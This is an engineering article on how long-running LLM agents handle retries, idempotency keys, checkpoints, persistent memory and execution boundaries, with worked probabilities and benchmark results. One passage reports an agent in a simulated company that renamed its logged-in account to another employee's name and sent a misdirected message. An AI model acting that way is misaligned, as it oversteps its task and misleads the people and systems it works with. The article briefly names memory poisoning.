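# Retries, memory and execution boundaries in long-running LLM agents

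## How a long-running agent works and why small failures add up

An LLM agent is a large language model (LLM) that works on a task by choosing an action, seeing the result and choosing again. The model on its own takes in text and produces text. Ordinary software around it, called the *harness*, builds the model's input, carries out the actions, stores state and handles errors. The best-known agents, such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, write software. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that software engineering accounted for nearly half of a sample of about one million agent actions, while customer service, sales and finance each accounted for a few percent at most.

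A *run* is one attempt at a task from start to end. A person can watch everything the agent does in a run of a few steps, but often nobody watches a run of hundreds. The outcome then depends on how the harness retries failed calls, stores notes and state for later, and limits what the agent can reach. These mechanisms also interact. If the harness loses its record of a payment, a sensible retry rule can cause a second payment.

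Engineers of distributed systems (programs that cooperate over networks that sometimes lose messages) worked out much of the theory before language models existed. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes two things that have changed since. A conventional program can repeat a request word for word, but a model writes the request afresh, so the second version may differ from the first. Also, a conventional integrity check confirms that a stored record is intact, which does little to catch an agent's note that was wrong when it was written.

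### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle inside OpenAI's coding agent, though other harnesses differ in detail. The first four steps below follow that description, and harnesses for long jobs add the fifth.

1. The harness builds the input. In Codex this is a list that holds standing instructions, definitions of the available tools, a message about file permissions and network access, a description of the working folder, and the user's request.
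2. The model takes in the list and produces either a final message or a *tool call*, which is a request to read or change something outside the model: run a command, query a database, send an email.
3. The harness executes the call.
4. The harness appends the result to the input and queries the model again.
5. The harness saves state, so that a crash does not cost the whole run.

Each tool result is added to the model's input, so the input grows with every call. The model can process only a limited amount of text at each step, called its *context window*, and a few hundred tool calls can fill it. When the input passes a set threshold, Codex replaces the conversation with a shorter version. This is called *compaction*, and anything the shorter version omits is no longer in the model's input.

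The loop stops when the model writes a message without requesting another tool, which is a weak sign that the task is done. If the model writes that a fix is live, the loop ends whether or not that is true. For this reason, *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) counts a verifier as one of a harness's parts, to check the result independently of the model's report.

Retries can happen at several points in this cycle. The harness may repeat a failed call to the model's provider, or repeat a tool call before the model has seen any error. If the error reaches the context, the model may request the same call again at the next step. The loop itself does not prevent all of these retries from happening during a single operation, such as a payment.

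Stored state comes in two main forms. A *checkpoint* is a saved copy of the agent's state from which a run can restart. *Persistent memory* is information that the agent stores outside the context window and can retrieve in later sessions. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) documents a harness that puts persistent memory in the system prompt at the start of a run, so any false note in it appears alongside the operator's rules for the agent's behaviour. Deliberately planting false notes or other malicious content in memory is called *memory poisoning*.

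The *execution boundary*, which sits between the model's request and its execution, is the set of enforced limits on the files, processes, networks, credentials, time and money that an agent can use. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) includes cost ceilings, timeouts and recursion limits among a harness's controls, along with the isolation of files and networks. A *sandbox* is an isolated environment that enforces part of the boundary. Codex's sandbox, according to Bolin, covers only the shell tool that Codex itself provides. Tools that a user connects through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for attaching outside services to agents, have to enforce their own limits. An agent that can't write outside one folder may still be able to charge a credit card. When the boundary or the agent's instructions leave a decision to a person, the agent stops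 and hands the decision over, which engineers call *escalation*.

### An overnight hotfix

Suppose an engineer leaves an agent running overnight to release a hotfix, a small, urgent software fix. The agent must deploy it to staging, the rehearsal copy of the system, and then to production, the copy that customers use. It must also bill three customers for the work, email each of them, post an announcement, and store a note for the next session about what it did.

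That makes ten writes. Nine are *side effects*, changes that a tool call makes outside the agent: two deployments, three charges, three emails and one post. The tenth is the note, which stays in the agent's persistent memory and will influence what it does the next day. The run also includes perhaps two hundred steps of reading logs, editing code, running tests and waiting for builds. In the morning, the engineer hopes to find that the run was *exactly-once*, meaning that every required side effect happened once and none happened twice.

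### The arithmetic of many steps

If a run needs N steps, and each step succeeds with probability p independently of the others, the chance that all succeed is p^N. At 99% per step, the chance that 100 steps all succeed is 0.99^100, or about 37%. The chance is below one half for runs of 69 steps or more.

Solving the formula for length shows that an agent with step accuracy p can run for at most ln(s)/ln(p) steps and still succeed with probability s. For a 50% chance of success, 99% step accuracy allows about 69 steps and 99.9% allows about 690. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that this growth is hyperbolic, so gains in step accuracy that look negligible on a short test can multiply the length of task an agent completes.

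Retries can make a long run much more reliable, but how much they help depends on whether the second attempt at a step fails independently of the first. If each step fails 1% of the time at the first attempt, and the harness retries each failed step once, independent attempts both fail only once in 10,000 times. All 100 steps then succeed with probability 0.9999^100, about 99%. The table gives the result for other cases, with the same 1% failure rate at the first attempt.

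| Chance that the retry fails too | Chance that all 100 steps succeed |
|---|---|
| 1% (independent failures) | 99% |
| 10% | 90% |
| 50% | 61% |
| 90% | 40% |
| 100% | 37% |

Real failures fall in the lower rows of this table for two reasons. First, an outage that blocks a charge at 2:00 will usually still block a retry five seconds later. Second, if the agent misreads the test results from staging, the misreading stays in its context and affects the retry and every later step. The agent then deploys a broken build to production, charges three customers for it, and announces that all is well.

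Experiments support the second reason. Sinha and colleagues gave models the plan and knowledge that a task required, so that only execution remained, and found that inserting wrong outputs into the history reduced later accuracy. Wang and colleagues cite an older observation that is consistent with this result. GPT-4's edits in a coding harness eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. The insertion experiment is better evidence because hard edits are more likely to fail repeatedly, regardless of what is in the history. Retries also don't reliably clear the original mistake. Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs and found no response that fully removed it.

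Retries also help only when a failure is detected. Wang and colleagues report tests by Kraishan (2026) in which agents flagged an explicit tool error in 91% of trials but a plausible wrong value in only 59%. If half of all failures go undetected, the 100-step run succeeds only 61% of the time, even if retries fix every detected failure.

The independent model is therefore a baseline, and researchers disagree mildly about how much it explains. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage* (2026) gives the example of a robot agent that reliably moves one coloured cube but fails completely when the task takes three moves in a row, and attributes such collapses to compounding. Independent compounding alone cannot explain this failure, because three steps that each succeed 95% of the time would still all succeed 86% of the time. The later steps must have become harder, or one error must have made the next more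 likely. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey, calls independent compounding a useful null model but not an empirical law. It instead describes a bimodal pattern in which runs either go well or fail badly, and nobody can yet reliably predict which.

Wang and colleagues offer a small model that behaves more like this. A run is clean, contaminated or irreversibly failed. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of becoming contaminated, and a contaminated run has a 5% chance of failing irreversibly. With no recovery, about 10% of runs survive 100 steps. If a contaminated run has a 25% chance per step of becoming clean again, about 60% survive. The numbers are invented for illustration, but they show that noticing and removing errors can let many more runs survive, even when errors begin just as often.

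Long runs can stay reliable when each step is small and the method is known in advance. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) had language models complete a version of the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs, in more than a million steps without a mistake. Without correction, even a 50% chance of doing this would require an error rate below one in 1.4 million steps. They split the work into tiny pieces, checked for errors locally and settled each move by vote, and the error rate per step stayed stable as the puzzle grew. The hotfix job is harder because a vote among models can't establish whether a charge that timed out went through, though it can settle what an invoice should contain.

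### Steps, hours and side effects

Engineers measure the length of a run in several largely unrelated ways. Wang and colleagues list loop iterations, tool calls, tokens (the word fragments that models process), clock time, changes to outside systems, participating agents and sessions. They show how these measures differ with a run from a simulated software company. An agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where a repository was, then copy the repository and start a server. It renamed the account it was logged in with to "Alex Turner", sent its question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. The run took 98 actions and 22 minutes, but the damage came from its only two changes to outside systems, the renamed account and the misdirected message.

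Repeated failures may turn a twenty-operation task into one of eighty, so a high step count can itself be a symptom of failure. Hours are no better as a guide to harm, and published figures mix the time an agent runs with the time a human would need for the same task. Anthropic measured running time in Claude Code in January 2026 and found that the median stretch of uninterrupted work lasted about 45 seconds, while the longest one in a thousand lasted over 45 minutes. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses human time instead. It measures how long a task would take a human expert if an agent is to succeed at it with a given probability. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* also uses human time. It reports that OpenAI estimated in October 2026 that its agents finished,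 without intervention, 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight.

The number of side effects tracks harm more closely than any other measure. If the hotfix agent reads the same log file forty times, it wastes time and money. If it bills a customer twice, someone outside the company loses money. Such actions are rare on average. Anthropic had Claude classify a sample of tool calls, each in isolation, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. At that rate, a run of 500 calls would contain four, though a job like the hotfix, with its charges and emails, would contain more. If each of the hotfix's nine side effects has a 1% chance of ending in a timeout that leaves the result unclear, at least one will do so on about one night in twelve.

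### Restoring the agent does not restore the world

At two in the morning, the charge to the second customer times out. The payment service may never have received the request, or it may have received and rejected it. It may have charged the customer, with only the reply lost. Or it may still be processing the request and complete the charge after the harness has stopped waiting, which is called a *late commit*. The harness receives the same error message in every case. This is an *ambiguous failure*, meaning that the caller cannot determine whether the side effect happened.

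Now suppose the harness crashes and restarts from a checkpoint saved just before the charge. The agent's context, plan and notes return to that moment, but the payment service has already processed the charge. The restored context shows that the second customer still owes the money, so the agent reasonably bills again. Wang and colleagues describe this as a weakness of current checkpoint systems, in which a restored agent can reissue payments that have already gone through. They add that agent frameworks often keep no record of which effects have already left the system. How much can be undone depends on where the effect landed. For example, a team can reset a test database but can't unsend an email.

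Several techniques narrow the gap between the agent's state and the world's. A *read-back* is a query made after a write to check whether it took effect. For example, the agent could ask the payment service for the customer's recent charges before trying again. An action is *idempotent* if doing it several times has the same effect as doing it once. Setting a server's version number to 4.2 is idempotent, but charging a card usually is not. A service can make a charge idempotent by accepting an *idempotency key*, an identifier that the caller sends with every attempt so that the service carries out the request only once. In *durable execution*, the harness logs each completed step so that a restarted run can reuse the logged results instead of repeating the steps, but a charge that went through just before the crash may be missing from the log. If a duplicate has already happened, the agent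 can use *compensation*, a second action that offsets the first. A refund returns the customer's money, but she may already have received two receipts and overdrawn her account.

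## Deciding which actions may be retried, by which layer and how often

Preventing a duplicate charge is easier than refunding one, and engineers can do most of that work before the run starts. They list every tool the agent can use and record what it changes, whether repeating a call does harm, and whether the agent can check afterwards that a call took effect. The harness then has a rule to follow if a charge times out when nobody is available to decide whether to retry it.

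### An inventory of tools

The table below does this for the hotfix job. Its entries for charges, deployments, emails and posts follow LIMBO, a set of six simulated services that *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) uses to test agents. Li modelled them on common production conventions, but real services vary, so an engineer has to check each one's documentation.

| Action | What it changes | Is a repeat harmless? | Read-back | After an unclear failure |
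|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read logs, check a build | Nothing | Yes | Not needed | Repeat |
| Deploy to staging | Reversible: redeploy the old version | No, each call starts a new deployment | List of deployments, up to date | Check, then decide |
| Deploy to production | Partly reversible: customers may already have used the new build | No | List of deployments, up to date | Check, then decide |
| Charge a customer | A refund offsets it but does not erase it | Only with an idempotency key | List of charges, up to date | Repeat with the same key |
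| Email a customer | Irreversible | No | Sent folder, two minutes behind | Wait, check, and ask a person if in doubt |
| Post an announcement | Deletable, but people may have read it | Only on platforms that accept a key | Up to date, three minutes behind, or missing, depending on the platform | Depends on the platform |
| Save a note | Reversible | Yes if it overwrites a named note, no if it appends | Read the note | Check, then decide |

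Email is the worst case in the table. The agent can't recall a message, the service doesn't accept an idempotency key, and the Sent folder updates after a delay. An agent that checks the folder ten seconds after a timeout finds nothing and may send the message again. Even an up-to-date folder can mislead the agent, because the original request may still be in progress when it checks.

Coding agents complicate the inventory because they usually have a shell tool, which can run any command. Listing a directory and deleting it are both calls to the same tool. The engineer therefore has to classify commands instead of tools, and treat any unclassified command as irreversible and unsafe to repeat.

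### What the Model Context Protocol's hints provide

A tool's developer usually knows more about it than the engineer who connects it to an agent, so it would help if the developer supplied the tool's classification. The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (2026) describe four yes-or-no hints that a server (the program that offers the tools) can attach to each tool. The *read-only* hint marks a tool that changes nothing. The *destructive* hint separates changes that delete or overwrite from changes that only add. The *idempotent* hint means that a second call with the same arguments is safe, and the maintainers give "safe to retry on failure" as its practical use. The fourth hint marks a tool that interacts with the outside world.

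If a tool has no hints, the client (the part of the harness that talks to the server) should assume that the tool writes, may destroy something and is unsafe to repeat. The maintainers report that many servers ship without hints and that clients differ in how strictly they apply these default assumptions.

The hints are advisory because servers write their own and the protocol has no way to check them. A server can label a tool read-only even if it deletes files. When developers first proposed the hints, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked how a client could use a flag that it couldn't trust. The compromise was to require clients to treat hints as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. A developer can also mislabel a tool by mistake, for example by marking a payment tool idempotent because the payment service accepts idempotency keys, even though the agent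 never sends one.

Even accurate hints leave out much of what a retry rule needs. A developer could reasonably mark an email tool as non-destructive because sending an email deletes nothing, yet the email can't be unsent. The idempotent hint covers only calls with the same arguments, and a model that regenerates a call may change them. The hints also don't indicate whether a read-back exists or how long it lags behind the write. Li's simulated tools have fuller descriptions, which include the fields that identify what a write is for, the read-back function, its delay and the action that would compensate for the write.

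The protocol's July 2026 revision did not change this. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) keeps the rule that clients must distrust hints from untrusted servers, and the changelog of the Model Context Protocol (2026) lists no change to the hints. New hints have been proposed, and a Model Context Protocol interest group is considering whether tools should also attach such information to their results. In May, the US National Security Agency's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) had warned that the protocol does not directly enforce idempotency. That leaves enforcement to client developers, who may overlook it.

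Before the July revision, a client whose connection broke could reconnect and collect the messages it had missed. Now it has to issue the request again under a new request ID, and the changelog lists no exception for writes. If the connection drops while a payment tool is working, a client that follows this rule mechanically sends the charge twice, and the server can't use the request ID to recognise the repeat. Under the Model Context Protocol's rules for web connections, the server must treat the broken connection as a cancellation and should stop work as soon as practical. But the tool may already have finished, according to the protocol's cancellation page (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

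The same revision also creates a legitimate reason to send a call twice. If a tool needs more information, such as a username, the server returns a request for it and the client resends the original call with the answer attached. A harness should not count this second call as a retry, and a tool should not charge anybody before it has the answer.

### Four kinds of failure

The right response to an error depends on whether the write happened and whether the same request could succeed later. Web services report errors with HTTP status codes, which help answer both questions but are not conclusive.

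| Failure | Typical signs | Did the write happen? | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transient | Rate limit (429), temporary unavailability (503) | No | Wait, then repeat |
| Permanent | Invalid or renamed field (400), unknown tool | No | Correct the request or report the problem |
| Ambiguous | Timeout, dropped connection, internal error (500) | Unknown | Repeat with the same key, or check first |
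| Refused | A person or a policy rejects the action | No | Don't repeat it or look for a way around |

The 500 row is easy to get wrong because the service may have performed the write despite reporting an error. LIMBO includes one fault in which the service performs the write and then returns a 500, and another in which it returns a 500 without performing the write. The agent sees the same response in both cases. A timeout is also ambiguous if the client connected and sent the request but got no response. If the client never connected, the service received nothing and a retry is safe.

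Some failures change category over time. The agent should treat an outage as transient at first, but stop and report it after enough failed attempts. A request that looks permanently invalid can also become valid. *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter*, a guide from Amazon Web Services, notes that a client error may turn into a success moments later, once new data has spread through the system. For example, if the hotfix agent creates a customer record and immediately bills that customer, the payment service may not have received the record yet.

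The Model Context Protocol sorts errors differently. Its *protocol errors* cover malformed requests and unknown tools, which a model is unlikely to fix. Its *execution errors* cover invalid input, violated business rules and failures of the service behind the tool, and clients should pass these to the model so that it can correct itself and retry. This works well for a date in the wrong format, but the same error flag can also cover a payment service that timed out and may already have made the charge. The tool's developer or the harness has to distinguish these cases.

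*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) presents a wrapper around tool calls that separates definite failures from ambiguous ones. It returns definite failures at once. After an ambiguous failure, it waits and checks whether the intended change is present. The check can return true, false or unknown, and the wrapper repeats the call only if the result is false. If the check still returns unknown when the attempts run out, the published algorithm reports a plain failure, which is risky because any software above the wrapper could then start the write again. It would be safer to report "outcome unknown" as a separate result.

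### Who can retry

Six layers of a typical agent system can repeat work, often without any record of what the others have done.

| Layer | What it repeats | Usual trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Client library (code that sends requests to a service) | One network request | Timeout, dropped connection, rate limit |
| Tool server | Its request to the service behind the tool | An error from that service |
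| Harness | One tool call, unchanged | An error from the tool server |
| Model | A tool call that it writes afresh | Error text in its context |
| Orchestrator (a program that divides work among agents) | One agent's whole subtask | A subtask that failed |
| Scheduler (a program that starts jobs at set times) | The whole run | A crash or an overrun |

The client library is the easiest layer to overlook, because it often retries by default. AWS documents a library that repeats requests after connection timeouts, read timeouts and closed connections. A read timeout is an ambiguous failure, and the library may already have sent the request several times before the harness sees its first error. Li found that every effect happened exactly once in 72% of runs, but in 50% after adding such invisible retries.

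When several layers retry the same action, their attempts multiply. Suppose the payment service is down, and the orchestrator, the model, the harness and the client library each allow three attempts. The orchestrator starts the billing subtask three times. Each time, the model requests the charge three times, which makes 9 requests. The harness tries each request three times, which makes 27 tool calls, and the client library tries each of those three times, which makes 81 calls to the payment service. If every call waits 30 seconds before timing out, the waiting alone takes about 40 minutes.

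Retries multiply just as sharply in ordinary services. AWS describes five layers with three tries each, which raise the load on a database 243-fold. In Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures*, a chapter of its book on site reliability engineering (the practice of keeping large services running), three layers produce 64 attempts because each layer allows three retries after the first attempt. Engineers should check whether a library's limit counts retries or total attempts.

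These figures are maximums. If calls fail independently 1% of the time, nearly every write needs only one attempt. The number of attempts reaches the maximum during an outage, when every call fails and extra load does the most damage.

AWS therefore recommends retrying at a single point in the stack, at least for operations that use few resources. Its advice on where to retry is less clear. Retrying at the top wastes the work lower layers have already done, yet AWS's *REL05-BP03 Control and limit retry calls* (2022) suggests limiting lower services to zero or one retry and leaving the rest to services above them. An engineer's blog, tianpan.co (2026), proposes a stricter limit for agents of at most two or three retries per operation across the whole stack.

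The harness is usually the best layer for retrying an agent's writes. The client library can't distinguish a request that charges a card from one that reads a balance. The scheduler would restart the hotfix from the beginning, which could repeat all nine side effects. The harness has the inventory, can resend exactly the same arguments, and can count the attempts. Engineers can then turn off retries of writes in the client library and the tool server. The model is still needed when a request must be corrected, because the harness can't determine, for example, that a renamed field now expects a customer number.

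The model is also the only layer whose retries can't be turned off with a setting. Telling it not to retry may help, but the harness still has to enforce the limit by rejecting further calls. The harness should count attempts by purpose, such as "charge customer 2 for this hotfix", because a model can reword the description on an invoice and make a repeated charge look like a new one.

Some retries need less care. In Mansoor and colleagues' experiment, the wrapper allowed one retry per tool operation, while the client retried the language model up to five times when the provider limited its requests. Retrying the model cannot charge a customer, because the model's output has no effect until the harness carries it out.

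### Waiting, budgets and deadlines

The layer responsible for retries needs a schedule. With *exponential backoff*, the wait doubles after each failure, usually up to a cap. With a starting wait of one second and a cap of one minute, the waits are 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and then 60 seconds. *Jitter* randomizes each wait, for example by picking a value between zero and the scheduled wait.

Without jitter, fifty agents that hit a rate limit in the same second and wait one second would all retry at once and hit it again. Google's *A Collection of Best Practices for Production Services* requires backoff with jitter in every client that makes remote calls. AWS also spreads out the start times of scheduled jobs, since many begin in the first seconds after midnight. Each machine has a different delay for these jobs but uses the same one every time, so that any resulting problem follows a pattern engineers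 can find.

Backoff alone can't stop a service from being overloaded. In Google's example, a service can handle 10,000 requests per second and receives 10,100. It rejects 100, which clients retry a second later on top of the normal traffic. The service then receives 10,200 requests and rejects 200, then 300. The excess, initially 1%, keeps growing and may crash the service, shifting its load to neighbouring services. Traffic may then have to fall far below its original level before the service recovers.

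A *retry budget* limits this growth by capping retries across many operations. Google suggests, for example, allowing 60 retries per minute across a whole process and treating further failures as final. AWS uses a *token bucket*, which allows retries freely while a stock of tokens lasts and then only at a fixed rate. According to AWS's *Retry behavior*, its libraries include a retry quota in their default mode. An agent needs a retry budget for the whole run as well as a limit for each operation, because 200 steps with three retries each could still add 600 calls.

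A *circuit breaker* stops all calls to a service once the service's errors pass a threshold. AWS prefers the token bucket because a breaker gives the system two very different modes, which makes it harder to test, and can delay recovery. A breaker may be more useful for agents, because every failed call adds error text to the context and requires another model query. With a breaker, the harness can tell the model once that billing, for example, is unavailable, and the agent can continue with work that doesn't depend on it. Engineers would still need to test both modes.

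Timeouts determine how many ambiguous failures occur. AWS chooses an acceptable rate of false timeouts, such as 0.1%, and sets the limit at the time within which 99.9% of requests finish. A write that times out only because it was slow is an ambiguous failure. At a 0.1% rate, the hotfix's nine side effects would produce at least one false timeout on about one night in 110. AWS describes a system with a limit of about 20 milliseconds in which requests timed out after each deployment because the limit also covered setting up a secure connection. A timeout that is too short on a payment tool would create doubt about charges that were going through normally.

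Very long timeouts can also exhaust a service's threads. Google gives the example of a service that receives 1,000 requests per second and has 1,000 worker threads, each handling one request at a time. If 5% of requests hang and the deadline is 100 seconds, the hanging requests would need 5,000 threads. About 80% of all requests then fail, rather than only the 5% that hang.

When one service calls another, it should pass on the time remaining for the request, which Google calls *deadline propagation*. If the first service allows 30 seconds and uses 7, the second has 23, and if the second uses 4, the third has 19. Without deadline propagation, the third service may keep working long after the first has timed out, which wastes effort on a search query and can produce a late commit on a charge. Deadline propagation makes late commits less likely, but a charge can still complete just before the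 deadline and its confirmation arrive just after.

### How blind retries become duplicates

None of these schedules makes a repeated write safe. Suppose the harness repeats a write until the service acknowledges it, without using an idempotency key or checking between attempts whether the write took effect. Each attempt fails ambiguously with probability q, independently of the others, and a fraction c of those failed attempts take effect anyway.

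The chance of exactly k failures before the first acknowledgement is q^k × (1 − q), so the average number of failures is q/(1 − q). Each took effect with probability c. The acknowledged attempt supplies the one effect that the task required, which makes all the earlier effects duplicates:

**expected duplicates per write = cq/(1 − q)**

The chance that a write produces no duplicate is (1 − q)/(1 − q + cq). Two sets of illustrative values show the range for 100 writes.

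| Situation | q | c | Expected duplicates | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conditions | 1% | 50% | 0.5 | 40% |
| Overloaded service | 50% | 90% | 90 | Almost 100% |

Under ordinary conditions, at least one of a single hotfix's nine side effects would be duplicated on about one night in 23. An engineer could test the agent for two weeks without seeing a duplicate. Overload raises both numbers in the formula because more requests time out and, if the service keeps working through its queue after callers stop waiting, more of the timed-out requests take effect.

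Capping the attempts protects the service from load, but can still leave duplicates or missing writes. With the overloaded values and a limit of three attempts, 100 writes produce about 66 duplicates on average, and about 12 writes end without an acknowledgement. A single attempt produces no duplicates, but half the writes end without an acknowledgement and about 5 never happen. To avoid both duplicates and missing writes, the harness needs information about what happened to earlier attempts, or a service that recognises repeats.

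The formula does not apply when no acknowledgement ever arrives, because the retries would never end. In that case, the maximum number of attempts is the product of the attempt limits at each layer. If the payment service processes 90% of the requests but every reply is lost, the 81 attempts from the earlier example charge one customer about 73 times.

Real failures also violate the independence assumption, because retries add load, which causes more timeouts. A harness that never retries can still produce duplicates. LIMBO includes a fault in which the network delivers one request twice and the agent sees an ordinary success.

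### Runaway loops

A retry loop can use up a user's allowance even when no attacker is involved and nothing outside the agent changes. The blog tianpan.co describes this pattern, though not a specific incident. An agent reaches a rate limit and retries, and the retries count against the same limit. The agent's requests then compete with each other for the rest of the session and exhaust the allowance without getting any work done.

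When the model requests each retry, the total number of tokens processed grows faster than the number of retries, because the harness sends the accumulated context with every query. If the context starts with L tokens and each failure adds d, then n queries process nL + dn(n − 1)/2 tokens. Starting from 50,000 tokens, with 1,000 added per failure, 100 failed attempts process almost 10 million tokens. Providers often charge less for text the model has recently processed, which lowers the bill but doesn't limit the number of retries.

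A harness can detect the simplest loops by looking for the same tool, purpose and error several times in a row. Agents also repeat calls for good reasons, such as checking every minute whether a build has finished. A limit on identical calls would interrupt this, so polling needs a deadline instead. Other loops produce no errors, so any check based on failed calls would have missed the agent that renamed its account and then kept waiting for a reply.

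A limit on spending or tokens stops the loops that these checks miss, but it can stop the run at any point, perhaps after the second customer is charged and before the harness records the charge.

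## Making a repeated write harmless

When the second customer's charge times out, the harness has three ways to avoid charging them twice. It can repeat the charge with an idempotency key, check the customer's existing charges before trying again, or wait until the original request must have finished and then check those charges.

The key is the strongest remedy, but only the service can offer it. In LIMBO, Li's set of simulated services, two of the eleven kinds of write that need a key accept one. Engineers need the other two remedies for the rest.

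### The idempotency-key protocol

The payment company Stripe documents its protocol in unusual detail. Its *Idempotent requests* and *Advanced error handling* describe these steps for version 1 of its interface.

1. The client creates a key before the first attempt. The key can be a random string, or it can come from something that already identifies the purchase, such as a shopping-cart number. The client also saves the key if it may have to retry after a restart.
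2. The client sends the key with the request.
3. Stripe checks the request. If the request is invalid or exceeds a rate limit, Stripe rejects it and saves nothing under the key, so the client can try again once it has fixed the problem.
4. Otherwise Stripe starts the charge and saves the response, whether it is a success or an error.
5. If the client sends the same key and the same parameters again, Stripe returns the saved response, marked as a replay, and does not charge again. If the original request is still running, the client may get a conflict error (409) and should wait before it repeats the request with the same key.

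If a request reuses an idempotency key with different parameters, Stripe returns an error. Stripe introduced this rule in *Requests that reuse idempotency tokens but alter request parameters* (2015), having previously rejected a reused key only if the client sent it to a different part of the interface. If a model rewords the invoice when it retries, the error blocks the second charge, but the model may then create a new key, which can start another charge. Stripe advises changing the parameters only after confirming that the original request did not succeed and is not still running.

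If the original request ended in an internal error (500), Stripe returns the same 500 to every repeat for as long as it keeps the key, even if the charge went through. Repeating the request is therefore harmless, but it doesn't show whether the charge succeeded. To find out, the client has to look up the charge or wait for Stripe to send a notification about it. Stripe suggests that the client store its own identifier with each new charge so that it can match the charge to its records later. Version 2 of the interface instead tries to complete the failed work and returns an updated response.

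Keys also expire. Stripe keeps them for at least 24 hours in version 1 and gives a 30-day window in version 2. Lead Bank keeps them for 48 hours, and Chargebee, a billing service, for 30 minutes. A service that has discarded a key treats the next request with that key as new. Suppose the hotfix agent asks a person about the failed charge at 2:00 and gets an answer at 8:00. A retry with the original key is still safe at Stripe, but at Chargebee it could charge the customer again. The harness therefore has to store the time of the first attempt with the key and stop retrying when the window ends. Stripe tells clients not to retry after that, with the old key or a new one, until they know what happened.

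A key's protection can also be limited to one region. According to AWS's *Ensuring idempotency in Amazon EC2 API requests*, a client that sends the same launch request and key to two regions gets a server in each. An agent that switches regions during an outage and retries a launch would lose this protection and could end up with two servers.

### Checking before a retry

A read-back works without any key if the agent can recognise its own write. Lecture slides from UT Austin give the example of an agent that doesn't know whether it opened a pull request, a proposed change to a code repository. If the agent searches by title, it may find a colleague's draft, another task's request or last week's abandoned attempt. It is safer to put a unique marker in the request when creating it and search for that marker afterwards. If the marker is there but the contents are wrong, the agent should stop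 and report the mismatch.

The check also has to cover the whole intended change. Mansoor and colleagues tested an invoice task in which a row could exist but lack required fields. A check that looked only for the row would report success on a half-finished write.

When an agent checks for an earlier write and finds nothing, the result is harder to interpret, especially if the listing lags. Li looked at episodes in which a write succeeded but the reply was lost, and the agent checked the listing before deciding whether to repeat the write. Agents produced duplicates in 0.8% of these episodes when the listing was up to date and in 13.4% when it lagged.

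Liu, Liu and Lu (2026), in *RetryBench*, turn this into a rule. A retry is justified in either of two cases:

- The service guarantees that repeating the same operation with the chosen key will have no further effect.
- In every situation consistent with the evidence, the original request has ended without an effect.

An empty listing does not satisfy the second condition. In RetryBench, it can mean that the request failed, is still running, or has finished without appearing in the listing. Retrying without a valid key creates a duplicate in the last two cases, while doing nothing leaves the write missing in the first. A status query can satisfy the condition if it distinguishes failed requests from pending ones. The rule depends on what the agent knew, so an unprotected retry counts as a mistake even if it causes no duplicate.

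### Why checking can't settle a late commit

Li proves that checking alone can't guarantee exactly-once behaviour if requests can stay in progress indefinitely. The proof concerns a write that does harm when repeated and can't carry a key. After the write times out, the request is either lost and never executes, or late and executes after some delay. Until a late write becomes visible, the agent sees a timeout followed by read-backs that find nothing in both cases.

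Suppose a policy acts only on what the agent observes and always completes the task within ten minutes when the request is lost. It must then resend the write within that time. If the request is instead delayed by fifteen minutes, the agent sees exactly what it would have seen for the first ten minutes had the request been lost, so it resends the write. The original then takes effect as well, and the customer pays twice. A policy with a one-hour limit fails in the same way when the delay is longer than an hour.

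The agent can still avoid the duplicate by asking a person or reporting the charge as uncertain, but it can't guarantee that the charge happens exactly once.

Li's other proposition shows that keys remove the dilemma. It assumes that the service carries out the request for each key at most once, returns the original outcome to repeats, and resumes an interrupted batch where it stopped. The agent then only has to repeat the request with the same key until it receives an acknowledgement. All copies of the request, including a delayed original and any network duplicates, carry the same key, so at most one takes effect, and the acknowledgement confirms that one did.

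Real services only partly meet these assumptions. Once a key expires, the service no longer prevents a duplicate. If Stripe has saved a 500 error under the key, repeating the request keeps returning that error instead of an acknowledgement, so the agent still needs to find out whether the charge happened.

*FinalityBench* (2026), a benchmark for payment decisions, contains 45 pairs of cases that resemble the two situations in Li's proof. In each pair, four systems show the same information in both cases when the agent has to decide, and the status queries return "unknown". One payment will later settle and the other will fail. Waiting may be the best first move in both cases. The cases match at the moment of decision, but *FinalityBench* does not establish that they would look the same under every longer sequence of checks.

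### The LIMBO experiment

LIMBO tests how often agents run into these problems. Its six services handle social posts, billing, tickets, email, database rows and deployments. In each episode, an agent carries out a task such as billing three customers and notifying the finance team, and LIMBO usually injects a fault into one of the agent's writes. A hidden ledger records every effect. A duplicate charge counts even if the agent later refunds it, because the customer was still charged twice. Requests still in progress when the agent finishes go on to complete, as they would in reality.

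Li injected twelve kinds of fault:

| What the agent sees | What happened | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Timeout | The write never executed | Check, then repeat |
| Timeout | The write executed, but the reply was lost | Check, then move on |
| Timeout | The write executes 90 seconds after the request | Same key, or wait and escalate |
| Timeout | The write executes between 40 seconds and 2 hours after the request | Same key |
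| Internal error (500) | The write never executed | Check, then repeat |
| Internal error (500) | The write executed | Check, then move on |
| Timeout on a batch | Half the batch executed | Check, then add the missing rows |
| Success | The network delivered the request twice | Send a key with the first attempt |
| Temporary unavailability (503) | The write never executed | Wait, then repeat |
| Rate limit (429) | The write never executed | Wait, then repeat |
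| Long outage | The write never executed | Stop and report |
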